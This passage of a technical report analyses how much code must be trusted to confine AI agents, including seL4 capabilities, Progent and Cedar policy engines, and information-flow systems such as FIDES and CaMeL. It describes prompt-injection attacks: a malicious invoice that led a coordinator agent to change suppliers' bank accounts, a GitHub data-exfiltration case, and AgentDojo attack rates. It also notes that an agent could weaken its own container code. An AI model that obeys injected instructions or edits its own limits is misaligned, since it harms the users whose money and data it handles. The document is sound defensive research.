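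Many harnesses are not set up that way. Barbaste and colleagues list four of the eleven (Aider, Pi, OpenCode and OpenClaw) as having no sandbox, and Claude Code's is optional. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026), a comparison of five harnesses, describes one whose security consists of permission checks inside the agent's own logic. In such a design, a fault in the voice feature or a plugin could in principle disable the checks.

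Codex has written rules and a sandbox on three operating systems, but it also uses a language model to review approval requests. That model is part of the trusted base for any action it can approve on its own. The rules and the sandbox reduce the damage from a bad approval only if they still apply to the approved action.

Users also have to know which controls enforce anything. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) treats a line in a project's instruction file as a preference, a permission rule as a control and a sandbox as a boundary that the operating system enforces. Users can switch these off. Only a managed policy, which their organisation sets, is beyond their control.

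### NanoClaw and what its line count leaves out

OpenClaw is a popular open-source assistant that can work across a user's whole computer and answers through messaging apps. In January 2026 Gavriel Cohen, a software engineer, released NanoClaw as a smaller, safer alternative. Cohen told VentureBeat that nobody reviews a code base of half a million lines. VentureBeat put NanoClaw's core logic at roughly 500 lines, which a person or another AI could audit in about eight minutes.

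By October 2026, NanoClaw's website listed about 29,300 lines of code for NanoClaw and 434,453 for OpenClaw. NanoClaw had 12 direct dependencies (outside packages it uses) and OpenClaw had 70. This line count and the earlier one for NanoClaw's "core logic" probably cover different things, since "core logic" can exclude a lot, but the program still seems to have grown quickly. Reading 29,300 lines at the speed of the original audit would take almost eight hours, longer than the "afternoon" the website still advertises.

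NanoClaw's main security advantage over OpenClaw is that it runs each agent session in a Docker container, which can reach only the files the user has chosen to share. OpenClaw relies on checks inside the application. By default, NanoClaw also keeps passwords outside the container in a separate product, OneCLI Agent Vault, which adds them to outgoing requests.

The line count leaves out Docker, the vault, the Node.js runtime and the operating system. If the limit is that the agent must not read the user's private files, Docker and the kernel are in the trusted base, because a fault in either could let the agent out of its container. If the limit concerns what the agent does with the user's accounts, the vault is in the trusted base too. The count also leaves out the model provider's agent software, which is fair because that software runs inside the container, and the container should still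 confine the agent even if the software is faulty.

NanoClaw's way of adding features creates another difficulty. A user who wants to connect Telegram, for example, runs a command, and a coding agent rewrites that user's copy of the program. This keeps each copy small, but a model then writes part of the trusted base. An audit of the published version doesn't cover the changes, so each user has to check their own copy. VentureBeat also reports that the assistant at Cohen's company can access the code base and refactor its own functions when told to. If those functions include the code that starts the containers, an agent under attack could weaken its own limits unless a person reviews the change.

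A container also leaves the agent's programs running on the host's Linux kernel, which has tens of millions of lines of code, though any one machine uses only a fraction of them. Stronger sandboxes reduce how much of the kernel a hostile program can reach. gVisor itself handles most of the requests a program makes to the kernel, and Firecracker runs the program in a small virtual machine. Both add their own code and still depend on the host kernel.

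Trusted code is hard to count even in a system with a tiny kernel. safeL4 is an operating system written in Rust, a language whose compiler rules out most memory errors. The compiler cannot fully check 1,765 of the kernel's 11,688 lines. *safeL4* (2026) reports that line counts don't fully represent the trusted base, and that Rust's standard libraries make up a large share of the trusted code in systems like safeL4.

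| Code | Lines | Date of count | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent, core only | About 100 | July 2026 | Barbaste and colleagues |
| seL4 kernel | 9,300 | Original version | Trustworthy Systems |
| safeL4 kernel | 11,688 | October 2026 | *safeL4* |
| NanoClaw | About 29,300 | October 2026 | NanoClaw |
| OpenClaw | 434,453 | October 2026 | NanoClaw |
| Claude Code | About 500,000 | March 2026 | Nolan |
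| Codex | About 1.1 million | July 2026 | Barbaste and colleagues |

### Two proposals for a small trusted base

Bhattarai and Vu's design, Trinity, has a trusted base with five parts: a parser, a policy engine, a component that labels data and checks where it flows, the tool adapters, and an append-only log. The model picks an action from a fixed list and fills in the details, and an adapter turns an approved action into a real request. A separate worker carries out the actions and receives only labelled summaries or extracted fields, never the untrusted documents that the model reads.

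They report no code for any of this. They propose targets for a future system, such as no forbidden actions in prompt injection tests, fewer than 5% of legitimate actions blocked, and a typical decision time under 50 milliseconds.

The list of five also omits part of the trusted base. Bhattarai and Vu prove that no model output can cause a forbidden action, but they assume that every action goes through the gate. Enforcing this requires a credential store, a sandbox and an operating system, none of which is on the list. Each kind of tool also needs its own adapter. Claude Code has 43 tools and OpenClaw has at least 109, so for a capable agent "the tool adapters" could be most of the code.

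*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) also names five trusted parts, all implemented in a Rust program called PunkGo, which records what agents do on a person's own computer. An agent submits each action to PunkGo. A boundary checker compares the action with the agent's permissions, an energy ledger charges it to the agent's budget, a validator checks its format, and an event log stores it. An audit prover can later show that a given entry is in the log.

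The log is a tree of hashes in which each hash depends on the ones below it, so changing an old entry changes the hash at the top. Zhang tested this by altering the third of five entries directly in the database, and PunkGo's verification failed as intended. Each action takes about a millisecond, which is negligible compared with the time a model takes.

The paper describes PunkGo as a verified kernel, but its proofs are sketches for human readers, and Zhang leaves machine-checked proof to future work. PunkGo doesn't run or contain anything. The agent runs a command itself and then reports the input, output and exit code to PunkGo, which checks the form of the report but cannot tell whether it is true. If the agent doesn't report a command, PunkGo has no record of it. PunkGo is therefore outside the trusted base for most limits on what an agent can do, because replacing it would change only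 the record.

PunkGo also doesn't log requests that it refuses, although failed attempts are often the first sign of an attack. Zhang argues that every attempt uses up some of the agent's budget, which discourages probing. But in the paper's sequence of steps, PunkGo checks the boundary before it works out how much budget a request uses, so a refused request appears to use none. Zhang also excludes attackers with root access, who could rewrite the database and rebuild the whole tree.

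The prototype that Ali and colleagues built falls between these two. Its policy rules and digital signature checks work, but its isolation, which they clearly label as simulated, runs within a single process and would contain nothing. They also report that the prototype keeps no record of requests it has already seen, so its signature check would accept an exact copy of an old one. A payment agent could therefore pay the same bill twice.

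### Duties that can leave

A permission check has to accept requests from the agent for as long as the agent runs, whereas most of coreboot stops running once the machine has booted. In this respect the check is like coreboot's System Management Mode handler, which stays active after boot.

Some of the work around the check can still finish before the agent starts. The firm could have a set-up program load the list of approved accounts, make it read-only and exit. That program would still have to be correct, but the agent could not attack it. Adding a supplier would then require a restart.

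Xie and colleagues' router, AEGIS, is meant to stop its own operator from reading or changing the traffic. Its sensitive part runs in an enclave, which the processor isolates even from the host's operating system. The hardware signs a hash of the code in the enclave, much as a TPM does in measured boot. The client compares this hash with the hash of a program it has built itself from audited source code, and sends nothing until the two match.

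Only three duties stay inside the enclave:

- ending the client's encrypted connection
- passing requests and replies on unchanged
- holding the list of permitted destinations

The untrusted host handles everything else, including logins, the choice of account, credential storage, billing and the management interface. It communicates with the enclave through 18 fixed fields, none of which can hold a network address or any part of a message. The list of destinations is part of the hashed code, so the host can select a provider by name but cannot redirect the traffic. Xie and colleagues also left out conversion between providers' formats, a common feature of routers, because copying bytes unchanged takes less code and is easier to check.

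The trusted path in AEGIS is 851 lines of code. That count excludes Amazon's hardware and presumably also the toolkit that runs the code in the enclave. When Xie and colleagues planted ten faults in the code, one coding agent found eight and another found all ten. Xie and colleagues also audited the code and proved theorems about the design on paper. The theorems assume that the code leaks nothing to the host, and a machine-checked proof of that is left to future work. AEGIS protects the conversation, but the host can still make requests fail.

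AEGIS can leave the providers' passwords with the host because its guarantee covers only the content of the conversation. The payment firm can't do the same, since anyone with the bank password can pay anyone. But it could reduce the amount of software it has to trust by moving the check to the end. In the path described earlier, the check comes before the adapter, so the firm has to trust the adapter to use the account that the check approved. If the check came last, it could read the account number from the finished bank request, compare it with the list, add the password and send exactly those bytes. The adapter and the parser for the model's text could then be as large and faulty as the harness, and in their place the firm would need to trust only a small parser for the bank's format.

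This works for the approved-list rule because the account number is in the final request. It wouldn't work for a rule that the firm must owe the money, because the request doesn't show whether it does. Zou and colleagues describe the same trade-off for programs on a computer. A check on what a tool is asked to do can miss another program that the tool starts, while a check on the resulting system calls can't distinguish a legitimate file write from one that an attacker prompted. Their design uses both checks, which means trusting the code for both.

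Wherever the firm puts the check, the kernel has to keep the agent's programs from accessing the check's memory or the password. If the kernel is Linux, it is far larger than all the other trusted code in this example.

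## Isolating agents with a verified kernel

seL4's small size and proofs make it an obvious candidate to replace Linux underneath a payment checker. Alhindi built a payments team on seL4 with five AI agents and five tools. The kernel determines which agent can use which tool, regardless of what the agents' model outputs.

### Capabilities and protection domains

On Linux, a program can usually do anything the user who started it can do, even if its job doesn't require it. On seL4, a program starts with no rights and can act only through capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable reference to one object, such as a piece of memory or a place to send messages, together with the right to use that object in stated ways.

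The kernel keeps each program's capabilities in a table in kernel memory, which no program can access. A program refers to a capability by its position in the table. It can ask the kernel to use the capability at position 5, but it cannot write a new one into the table.

Alhindi built the team with Microkit, a toolkit for seL4 systems whose structure does not change after they start. Microkit's basic unit is the protection domain, a program with its own memory and table of capabilities. A channel lets one domain call another. Agent frameworks typically run all their agents and tools in a single process, so an attacker who takes over one agent gets the rights of all of them. Alhindi instead gave each agent and tool its own domain.

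The coordinator agent takes the user's request, divides the work and maintains the bank's list of payees. The email agent reads messages from suppliers. The invoice agent compares each invoice with the firm's orders and receipts, the approval agent approves payments, and the payment agent makes them. The tools, each a small C program, are a mailbox, the firm's records, a calculator, a ledger that agents can add to but not alter, and a simulated bank.

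Access to a whole tool can give an agent too much power, so the bank has a separate channel for each of its four functions: approving a payment, making one, reading the bank's status and adding a payee. The payment agent can make payments and the approval agent can approve them, but neither can do both.

This would also limit an attack that Invariant Labs described in 2025. An agent reading a public GitHub repository found a planted message with instructions to copy data from the user's private repositories into a public one. The agent's access token covered all of these repositories, so the copying worked. In Alhindi's design, a tool would hold the token, and an agent that reads public messages would have no channel to the private repositories.

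### One permitted call and one refused call

Suppose the approval agent has approved an invoice for €1,240 and the coordinator asks the payment agent to pay it. The payment agent's program sends the task to the model, which returns a call to the bank's pay function.

1. The program writes a short message with the details of the payment and invokes the capability for the pay channel.
2. The kernel finds that capability in the payment agent's table and switches the processor directly to the bank's program. It also passes on the capability's badge, a number that the caller cannot change.
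3. The bank's program looks up the badge in a table made when the system was built. The entry shows that the caller is the payment agent and the function is payment.
4. The bank makes the approved payment, records who requested it and replies.

Suppose an email tells the email agent to pay a stranger, and the model returns a call to the same function. The email agent's only channel is to the mailbox. Its table contains no capability for the bank at any position, so the kernel refuses the call and the bank's program never runs. The agent's program does not need its own permission check, and an attacker who replaces that program gains no new rights.

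Badges also prevent impersonation. The bank and the ledger identify the caller from the badge and ignore any name in the request, so a hijacked agent cannot record its actions under another agent's name.

Agents hand work to each other through shared memory, because a call over a channel blocks the caller until the reply arrives, and an agent can take minutes to reply. Two agents that work together share two regions, one for tasks and one for replies, and each agent can write to only one of them. If an agent tries to write to the other region, the kernel stops it and notifies a supervisor program, which leaves that agent stopped while the others continue.

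Each agent also has a fixed budget of processor time, and a tool runs on the budget of the agent that called it. A hijacked agent that floods the bank with requests therefore uses up only its own time.

The kernel checks which function an agent calls, but not whether the call is sensible, so an approval agent can still approve a false invoice. The kernel also doesn't inspect the text agents exchange, so an instruction hidden in an email can pass from one agent to the next over permitted links.

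### Checking the whole team before it runs

Meta's Rule of Two is a rule of thumb for limiting prompt injection. It says that an agent should have at most two of these three properties:

- U: it reads untrusted input.
- P: it can reach private data.
- C: it can change something or send something out.

People normally apply the rule to one agent at a time, which misses the case where one agent reads a malicious email and passes the text to another agent that can make payments.

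Alhindi extended the rule to teams. The author of a team labels each tool function U, P or C where the label applies. *F(a)* is the set of functions that agent *a* can call. One agent can pass text to another if they share a link, or if it writes to a tool that the other reads. *R(U)* is the set of agents that untrusted text can reach, either directly from a tool or through other agents, and *R(P)* is the same for private data. The team fails if:

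```
there is an agent a in R(U) ∩ R(P)
such that F(a) contains a function labelled C
```

In other words, it fails if untrusted text and private data can both reach an agent that can act. The table applies this test to the five agents.

| Agent | Its labelled functions | How untrusted text reaches it | How private data reaches it | Result in the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Mailbox (U) | Directly | From the invoice agent | Passes, because it cannot act |
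| Invoice | Records (P), ledger (C) | From the email agent | Directly | Fails |
| Coordinator | Bank status (P), payees, ledger and stopping agents (C) | From the invoice agent | Directly | Fails |
| Approval | Records (P), approving and ledger (C) | Through the ledger | Directly | Fails |
| Payment | Bank status (P), paying and ledger (C) | Through the ledger | Directly | Fails |

No agent has all three labels, so each one passes when checked alone. The team fails because of the way its members are connected.

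The check reads the channels and links from the files that define the system, and the kernel blocks any others. But the labels are the author's judgement, and the result does not show how serious a failure is. The invoice agent fails the check although it can change only the ledger. The coordinator is more dangerous because it can change the accounts that later payments go to.

Alhindi fixed the team by replacing the email agent with a parser that doesn't use a model. The parser returns only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier, or reports that the email is not an invoice. The check treats these fields as safe, so *R(U)* is empty and the team passes.

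The parser is now part of the trusted base, so it has to read hostile email without being taken over, and it should reject a "supplier name" that is really an instruction. This approach works because the team needs only four fields. An agent that summarises customers' complaints has to read the complaints, so its developer would instead have to remove its access to private data, its power to act or its links to other agents.

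### A malicious invoice

To test the prediction, Alhindi sent the team an email from a supplier's usual address with a genuine invoice for office chairs. The email said the supplier had changed banks. A note for "any AI assistant" said the firm's owner had confirmed the new account by phone, and asked for the bank's records to be updated before anyone approved the invoice. The email was dated 24 October and the supposed call 29 October, an inconsistency a careful clerk might have noticed. The mailbox also held honest invoices from two other suppliers.

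Alhindi ran each team 40 times, restarting the system each time, and asked the coordinator to process the mailbox.

| Outcome | Original team | Team with the parser |
|---|---|---|
| The note reached the coordinator | 23 | 0 |
| The coordinator changed a supplier's account | 7 | 0 |
| A payment went to the attacker | 0 | 0 |

In one run, the coordinator also replaced the other two suppliers' accounts. The attacker received no money because the team had approved each invoice with the old account before the change. But the next payment to the supplier would have gone to the new account.

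A rule that money may go only to approved accounts would not have stopped this attack, which changed the list of approved accounts. Since the coordinator can edit that list, its model is part of the trusted base for the rule. The parser removes this particular route to the coordinator. The firm could also remove the function for adding payees from all the agents and give it to a person.

The zeros in the last column are stronger evidence than 40 runs would normally provide, because no permitted path could carry the note to an agent. But they depend on the parser, and a single attack email tests it only lightly.

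### AgentDojo on seL4

The second experiment used AgentDojo's banking and Slack environments, which have 37 user tasks and 249 pairs of a task and an attack. Alhindi ran every case three times. The agent ran on seL4, while the simulated bank, messages and scoring ran on an ordinary host computer. The agent had a separate channel for each function. When it made a permitted call, a program on seL4 issued a signed ticket, and the host ran the function once for that ticket.

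In one configuration the agent had a channel for every function, and in the other it had channels only for the functions that AgentDojo's reference solution uses for the user's task. The model saw the full list of functions in both, so only the capabilities differed.

| Measure | All functions | Only the functions the task needs |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 48% | 7% |
| Tasks done under attack | 46% | 43% |
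| Tasks done without an attack | 68% | 58% |

Attacks succeeded in 52% of cases when AgentDojo ran on its own, and moving the agent to seL4 made little difference by itself. When the agent's capabilities were restricted, the model attempted 2,095 calls under attack to functions it did not have, and the kernel rejected all of them.

With the limits in place, the share of tasks completed fell from 68% to 58%, a loss of about one in seven of the tasks completed without them. Alhindi reports no significant drop, but a test with 37 tasks can easily miss a moderate loss. Some tasks failed because the model called a function it did not need and the kernel blocked the call. Showing the model only the functions it is allowed to use might avoid some of these failures.

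All the attacks that still succeeded used only functions the task needed. About half sent money to the attacker through the payment function, which the agent needed to pay a bill. Stopping those requires checking the recipient as well as the function.

The model, gpt-4o-mini, dates from 2024, and a current model might resist more injections or carry out attacks better. Alhindi therefore also replaced the model with a script that made every call the attacker's goal required. With all functions available, the script succeeded in 248 of the 249 cases. With limited capabilities, the kernel blocked 181 of those 248 (73%), and the other 67 succeeded.

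If the attacker controls the agent's code, about a quarter of the attacks still work. This result is a better measure of the kernel's contribution than the fall to 7%, because it does not depend on how the model responds to injected text.

Even that result depends on nearly ideal permissions. Alhindi chose them separately for each task, using that task's reference solution. A general banking assistant must have its permissions before anyone knows what the user will ask. It would therefore need access to functions for many different tasks, and more attacks would probably succeed against it.

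### What the seL4 proofs leave out

In the talk *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, Andronick warns that downloading seL4 does not give someone a verified kernel, and that a verified kernel does not make the whole system secure. Both warnings apply to isolating AI agents.

Alhindi ran a debug build of seL4 on an emulated 64-bit Arm board, using the kernel version that supports processor-time budgets. The proofs do not cover this combination. They also exclude debug interfaces and the hardware that controls which memory a device can access, according to seL4's *Verified Configurations*.

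The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* reports that one of the missing proofs, confidentiality for 64-bit Arm, is now complete. The version with time budgets has a proof of functional correctness on RISC-V, and engineers plan to adapt that proof to 64-bit Arm.

The device drivers will be harder to isolate. Eleven of the system's 22 protection domains contain drivers and networking code. Many devices can write to memory without going through the processor, so a faulty driver could make its device overwrite another program's memory. Preventing this requires the access-control hardware that the proofs don't cover.

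The agents reach their model through a relay program on the host, outside seL4. The relay holds the model's access key and carries every conversation. An attacker who replaced it could read the firm's private records as the agents sent them to the model, so the relay is in the trusted base for confidentiality. But a replaced relay could not give the email agent access to the bank, because tool calls stay inside seL4.

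The seL4 Foundation has also released seL4 17.0.0 and Microkit 2.4.0, which fix security problems in code that the proofs do not cover. Anthropic had reported several of these problems. Alhindi used the older Microkit 2.3.1, so anyone building on the prototype would need to update Microkit to get the fixes.

The analysis also assumes a fixed team, so it would not suit an agent that creates other agents while it works. seL4 can grant and revoke capabilities while running, but then there would no longer be one complete description to check in advance. Most agent frameworks do not run directly on seL4. Alhindi wrote the agents' loop in MicroPython, a small version of Python. Existing frameworks could run in a Linux virtual machine on top of seL4, but they would lose some of the guarantees.

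### Auditing a 60,207-line report

The payments team has 43 channels and 74 memory regions. Before the team runs, Microkit produces a 60,207-line report of every kernel object and capability. Reading the report at the speed VentureBeat assumed for NanoClaw would take 16 hours, and no one could concentrate on such repetitive text for that long.

Long lists are normal for seL4. A presentation by NICTA (2012), the Australian research organisation where seL4 began, reports 3,600 capabilities and 3,500 objects for the start-up code of an earlier system. Even a small group of programs needs many pieces of memory, and the kernel tracks each one.

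A person can more easily read the short policy file, which lists each agent's tools and the agents it can pass work to. For that to be enough, three translations have to be correct:

1. Alhindi's generator turns the policy file into a system description for Microkit. It has no proof, and Alhindi lists it as trusted.
2. Microkit turns the system description into the full list of capabilities. Weibel, Kocsis and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying the seL4 Microkit*, report an automatic method for verifying this step. Trustworthy Systems' *Verifying seL4 Microkit-based systems* still describes a verified translation as work in progress.
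3. A start-up program creates the listed capabilities when the machine boots. seL4's list of verified configurations includes a proof of system initialisation for only one board, which has a 32-bit Arm processor.

A separate program can also check the result. The whole-team check reads the agents' channels from the long report, so it would include a channel that the generator had added by mistake. But it reads the shared memory regions from the system description, so it would miss any mistake Microkit made in translating them.

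So auditing the report realistically requires a program. An auditor would read the policy file and the labels, then run a checker that compares the policy with the final list of capabilities. That checker could be small, and unlike the kernel, it would not have to run while the agents are working.

### Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine

Amazon already uses a verified isolation program in EC2, its cloud service for renting virtual machines. A hypervisor runs several virtual machines on one computer and keeps them apart. Amazon's Nitro Hypervisor also handled device drivers and business logic, which made it hard to prove correct. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* explains how engineers moved the isolation code into a small new program, the Nitro Isolation Engine.

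The hypervisor still decides which virtual machines to create and when to run them, but it no longer has direct access to their memory. It has to send a request to the engine, which checks it before acting. This resembles coreboot's practice of doing the minimum and leaving choices to another program, except that the engine stays in place to check every later request.

The engine is written in a subset of Rust that leaves out features that are hard to reason about. The proof announced in *Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan, 2025) had about 260,000 lines of models and proofs and has since grown to 330,000. The verified operations follow their specification, always finish, and have no memory errors or runtime errors.

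The proof of confidentiality compares two states of the machine that look the same to an observer but contain different secrets. After any operation, the two states must still look the same to that observer, except for information the specification allows to be revealed. If an operation set a public value to 1 only when a secret value was 1, the observer could tell the states apart, and the proof would fail. A separate proof of integrity shows that operations on one virtual machine do not change another's private state.

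In *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, Saidi calls Nitro the first formally verified cloud hypervisor, but the proof covers only part of the engine. Chong, Dockins and colleagues, who worked on the verification, say it covers the main operations for managing virtual machines, power management, various utilities and some memory fault handling, but not yet PCI device management or the virtual interrupt controller. Saidi says the proofs also assume that the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct. Amazon plans to let third parties inspect the code and the proofs, but for now customers largely have to rely on the company's account.

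All of Amazon's Graviton5 machines use the engine, which makes it more practical for most firms than a prototype on seL4. The payment firm could run its agent in one virtual machine, and its checker and bank password in another. If an attacker took over the agent's Linux kernel, they would still have to get past the isolation engine or find a flaw in the checker's network interface. The checker would still depend on its own copy of Linux, but the agent's programs would no longer run on that copy.

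However, a virtual machine is a coarse boundary. Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024), which covers Amazon's more isolated type of virtual machine, advises treating the whole enclave as compromised if any one component is. To separate approval from payment as Alhindi did, the firm would need a virtual machine for each agent. It would also need its own way to identify callers, since the engine does not attach badges to tool calls.

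### Omega and confidential virtual machines

A firm may also want protection from the cloud company itself. In a confidential virtual machine, the processor prevents the host's hypervisor from reading the machine's memory. Giving each agent its own confidential virtual machine slows start-up and limits how many agents a server can run. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) measured a start-up time of about 18 seconds, and the AMD processors used in the study support only about 500 such machines per server.

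The Omega system puts many agents in one confidential virtual machine and separates them using privilege levels built into the processor. A small monitor runs at the highest level, where it measures the software as it loads and controls what the lower levels can access. The next level contains the platform and an orchestrator, which checks messages and tool calls against written rules. The agents and the language model run at the lowest level, without direct network access. Omega also uses NVIDIA processors that protect the model's data while the model runs.

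This keeps the cloud company's software out of the trusted base but adds a lot of software inside the virtual machine. Omega's platform uses Linux, and its orchestrator is a Python program. *Rethinking the confidential cloud through a unified low-level abstraction for composable isolation* (2025) objects more generally that each extra isolation mechanism adds code that must be trusted.

The proof in Omega concerns attestation, the process by which a user checks what software is running. Bodea and colleagues used an automatic tool to prove that if the check succeeds, the result came from a genuine copy of Omega. The proof covers a model of the messages, not the program that sends them, and it assumes that the hardware's reports are correct. It does not cover whether one agent can break into another.

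Bodea and colleagues tested their prototype without the measured start-up. The prototype also did not yet use the processor's privilege levels to separate the agents from the platform, so they estimated the overhead of that separation from a smaller experiment. The speed results are still useful, but the tests provide no evidence that the separation withstands an attack.

Omega was also tested against five kinds of prompt injection. Attacks succeeded in 90% to 100% of cases without Omega's rules and in none with them, although stopping one kind depended on the user refusing a suspicious request. The rules produced this result, and they might have worked equally well in an ordinary process outside the agent.

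Rules can also be wrong, however well the system isolates the program that enforces them. One rule printed in the paper is meant to stop an agent from buying an item twice, but it permits calls to "buy_item" and counts calls to "but_item", so the count would never reach the limit. This is probably a misprint, since the tested rule blocked the attack, but a verified kernel would have enforced the misspelled rule just as reliably.

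## Checking each action: rules on tool calls and on the flow of data

Suppose the payment agent has permission to call the bank's pay function, and the model returns a call that sends a supplier's $1,200 to a thief. The kernel in Alhindi's system would allow this call, so another program has to check the call's arguments. It can check the recipient against written rules, or it can trace where the account number came from and reject the call if the number came from an untrusted file.

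### Rules on a tool call

A policy engine takes a request and a set of rules and answers allow or refuse. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe one for AI agents. Each Progent rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and can set conditions on the arguments. In slightly simplified notation, the firm's rules might be:

```
allow  pay        when recipient in [approved accounts] and amount <= 10000
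forbid pay        when recipient == "account of a closed supplier"
allow  read_file
```

Progent handles every tool call in the same way:

1. It selects the rules for that tool.
2. It tries the forbid rules first, and blocks the call if one matches.
3. It then tries the allow rules, and passes the call on unchanged if one matches.
4. If no rule matches, it blocks the call.

The thief's account is not on the list, so the call fails at step 4. By default, the agent gets an error message with the reason and can try something else. The check does not use a model, so the wording of an attack does not affect the decision.

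A few fixed rules can stop many attacks. Ali and colleagues checked calls to AgentDojo's tools against two such rules. The first requires every recipient or other destination to appear in the user's request or in the organisation's directory. The second blocks risky actions, such as deleting something or changing a password, unless the user's request contains a matching word.

| Environment | Attacker goals blocked | User tasks still possible |
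|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 238 of 240 | 40 of 40 |
| Travel | 79 of 120 | 20 of 20 |
| Banking | 143 of 144 | 15 of 16 |
| Slack | 63 of 84 | 16 of 21 |

These figures come from replaying AgentDojo's reference calls without a model, so they show which calls the rules stop but not what an agent would do after a refusal. Ali and colleagues also left out 361 of the 949 pairs, mostly because AgentDojo has no reference calls for them.

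The attacks that got through used destinations that the rules permit. In Slack, the agent sends a phishing link to a real colleague, and in the travel environment it writes a hotel review for the attacker. The rules also caused six tasks to fail. Five of them involve inviting someone whose email address is on a web page but not in the request or the directory.

### Rules written by a model

Fixed rules for an assistant that handles many kinds of tasks would have to be very broad, so Progent has a language model write rules for each task and update them as the agent gathers more information.

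Suppose a user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first, the rules allow only a search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent emails to Slack, so the model proposes rules for reading email and posting to Slack. These add permissions, so they need approval. After the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the model narrows the posting rule to that name, and the change takes effect immediately. One of the emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. If the model follows it and proposes a rule for sending email, that rule also needs approval.

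Progent uses Z3, one of the provers that GNATprove relies on, to tell the two kinds of change apart. If *A(P)* is the set of calls that rules *P* allow, Progent accepts new rules *P′* automatically only if:

```
A(P′) ⊆ A(P)
```

An agent's permissions therefore cannot grow without approval, but they can still be wrong. Suppose a user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the agent has to get the account number from the file containing the bill. If the first rules allow payments to any account, an update that narrows them to the account in the file passes automatically, even if a thief wrote the number. If the first rules allow no payments, an update that allows payments to that account needs approval, and the approver has to notice that the account is wrong.

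On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the author of the rules. In this test, Shi and colleagues had Progent approve every added permission automatically, to imitate a careless user, so the reduction came entirely from the model's rules. When the first set of rules was kept for the whole task, 2.5% of attacks succeeded. When a person reviewed the first rules and every added permission, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of updates added permissions, so this kind of review may be practical.

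*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) objects that systems for turning ordinary language into formal rules usually rely on a model call that nobody validates, so nothing guarantees that the rules are correct. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) instead criticizes Progent because people make mistakes when they write the rules by hand. It also warns that hostile text in a tool's output could lead Progent's update step to loosen the rules. Unless a person reviews the rules, the model that writes them is part of the trusted base.

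### Cedar's proved model and tested code

The engine itself can also have bugs. Amazon's Cedar, an open-source language for permissions in ordinary applications, has had more careful checking than most. A Cedar request names a principal (who is asking), an action and a resource, and can include other facts as context. The firm's rules in Cedar could look like this, with amounts in cents:

```
permit(principal == Agent::"payments", action == Action::"Pay", resource)
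when { context.amount <= 1000000 };

forbid(principal, action == Action::"Pay", resource)
when { !(resource in AccountList::"approved") };
```

Cedar allows a request if at least one permit rule matches and no forbid rule does. Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, explain how its developers wrote a short model of the language in Lean and proved seven properties of it:

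- If any forbid rule matches, the answer is deny.
- If no permit rule matches, the answer is deny.
- If the answer is allow, some permit rule matched.
- The order of the rules, and any duplicates, make no difference.
- When Cedar selects only the rules relevant to a request, to save time, the answer is the same as with all of them.
- A rule that passes Cedar's validator never causes a type error, such as comparing a number with a name.
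- Every function finishes.

The sixth property matters because Cedar ignores any rule that causes an error during evaluation. A misspelled attribute in a forbid rule could therefore remove the ban without anyone noticing. The validator prevents this by checking each rule in advance against a list of the names and types the application uses. It should also catch a misspelled action, like the one in Omega's printed rule.

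Customers run a separate version of Cedar written in Rust, and the proofs do not cover it. The table gives lines of code.

| Part | Lean model | Lean proofs | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parser | None | None | 4,114 |
| Evaluator and authoriser | 897 | 347 | 4,877 |
| Validator | 532 | 4,686 | 6,702 |

The developers compare the two versions with a program that generates random rules, data and requests, gives them to both versions and reports any difference in the answers. They run each test for six hours a day, and most tests try millions of inputs in that time. They also test some properties of the Rust code directly, because some parts of it, such as the parser, have no model.

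The proofs exposed four bugs, all in the validator. Random testing found 21 more, ten by comparing the versions and 11 by testing the Rust code directly. Some of those ten were mistakes in the model, such as rejecting a valid way of writing an internet address. Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that random testing missed. In one, the Rust evaluator incorrectly implemented the `in` operation, which the approved-list rule above depends on. The developers have fixed all of these bugs, but the `in` bug shows that code can pass random tests against a proved model and still differ from it.

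They considered running the Lean model itself, which was slightly faster than the Rust version, with a median of 6 microseconds per decision against 10. They decided against it because few programmers know Lean, it lacks useful libraries, and faults would be hard to trace through the C code it generates.

The code that must run for each request is fairly small. The firm can run the validator when someone writes a rule and leave it out of the running system, much as coreboot's early stages finish before the payload starts. The Rust parser, evaluator and authoriser total about 9,000 lines, roughly the size of the original seL4 kernel. But the repository has another 31,391 lines of Rust, some of which may also have to be correct.

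### Following the data

A recipient rule needs a list of good recipients, which the firm may not have. Information-flow tracking relies on the source of the data instead. It labels each piece of data, for example with U for untrusted or S for secret, and gives the same label to anything computed from that data. The pay function can then reject a recipient labelled U, and a function that sends email outside the firm can reject text labelled S.

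Tracking the flow of data is difficult with a language model, because any part of a prompt can affect any part of the reply. Once the model has read an untrusted file, the harness has to label everything the model produces from then on as untrusted, and the agent can no longer pay anyone.

FIDES, a Microsoft system described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), avoids this by hiding untrusted data from the main model. It stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to a tool without reading the contents. If the agent needs to know something about the contents, a second, quarantined model with no tools reads them and answers in a fixed format, such as yes or no. With suitable rules enforced, FIDES stopped all the attacks in AgentDojo. It also completed 8% more tasks on average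 than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1.

CaMeL, a 2025 system from a team that includes AgentDojo's lead author, also uses two models. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), the privileged model turns the user's request into a Python program, and the quarantined model handles the untrusted data. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes a special interpreter that runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks the rules before each tool call. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that even CaMeL's restricted Python has features that make it hard to give strong guarantees about data flow.

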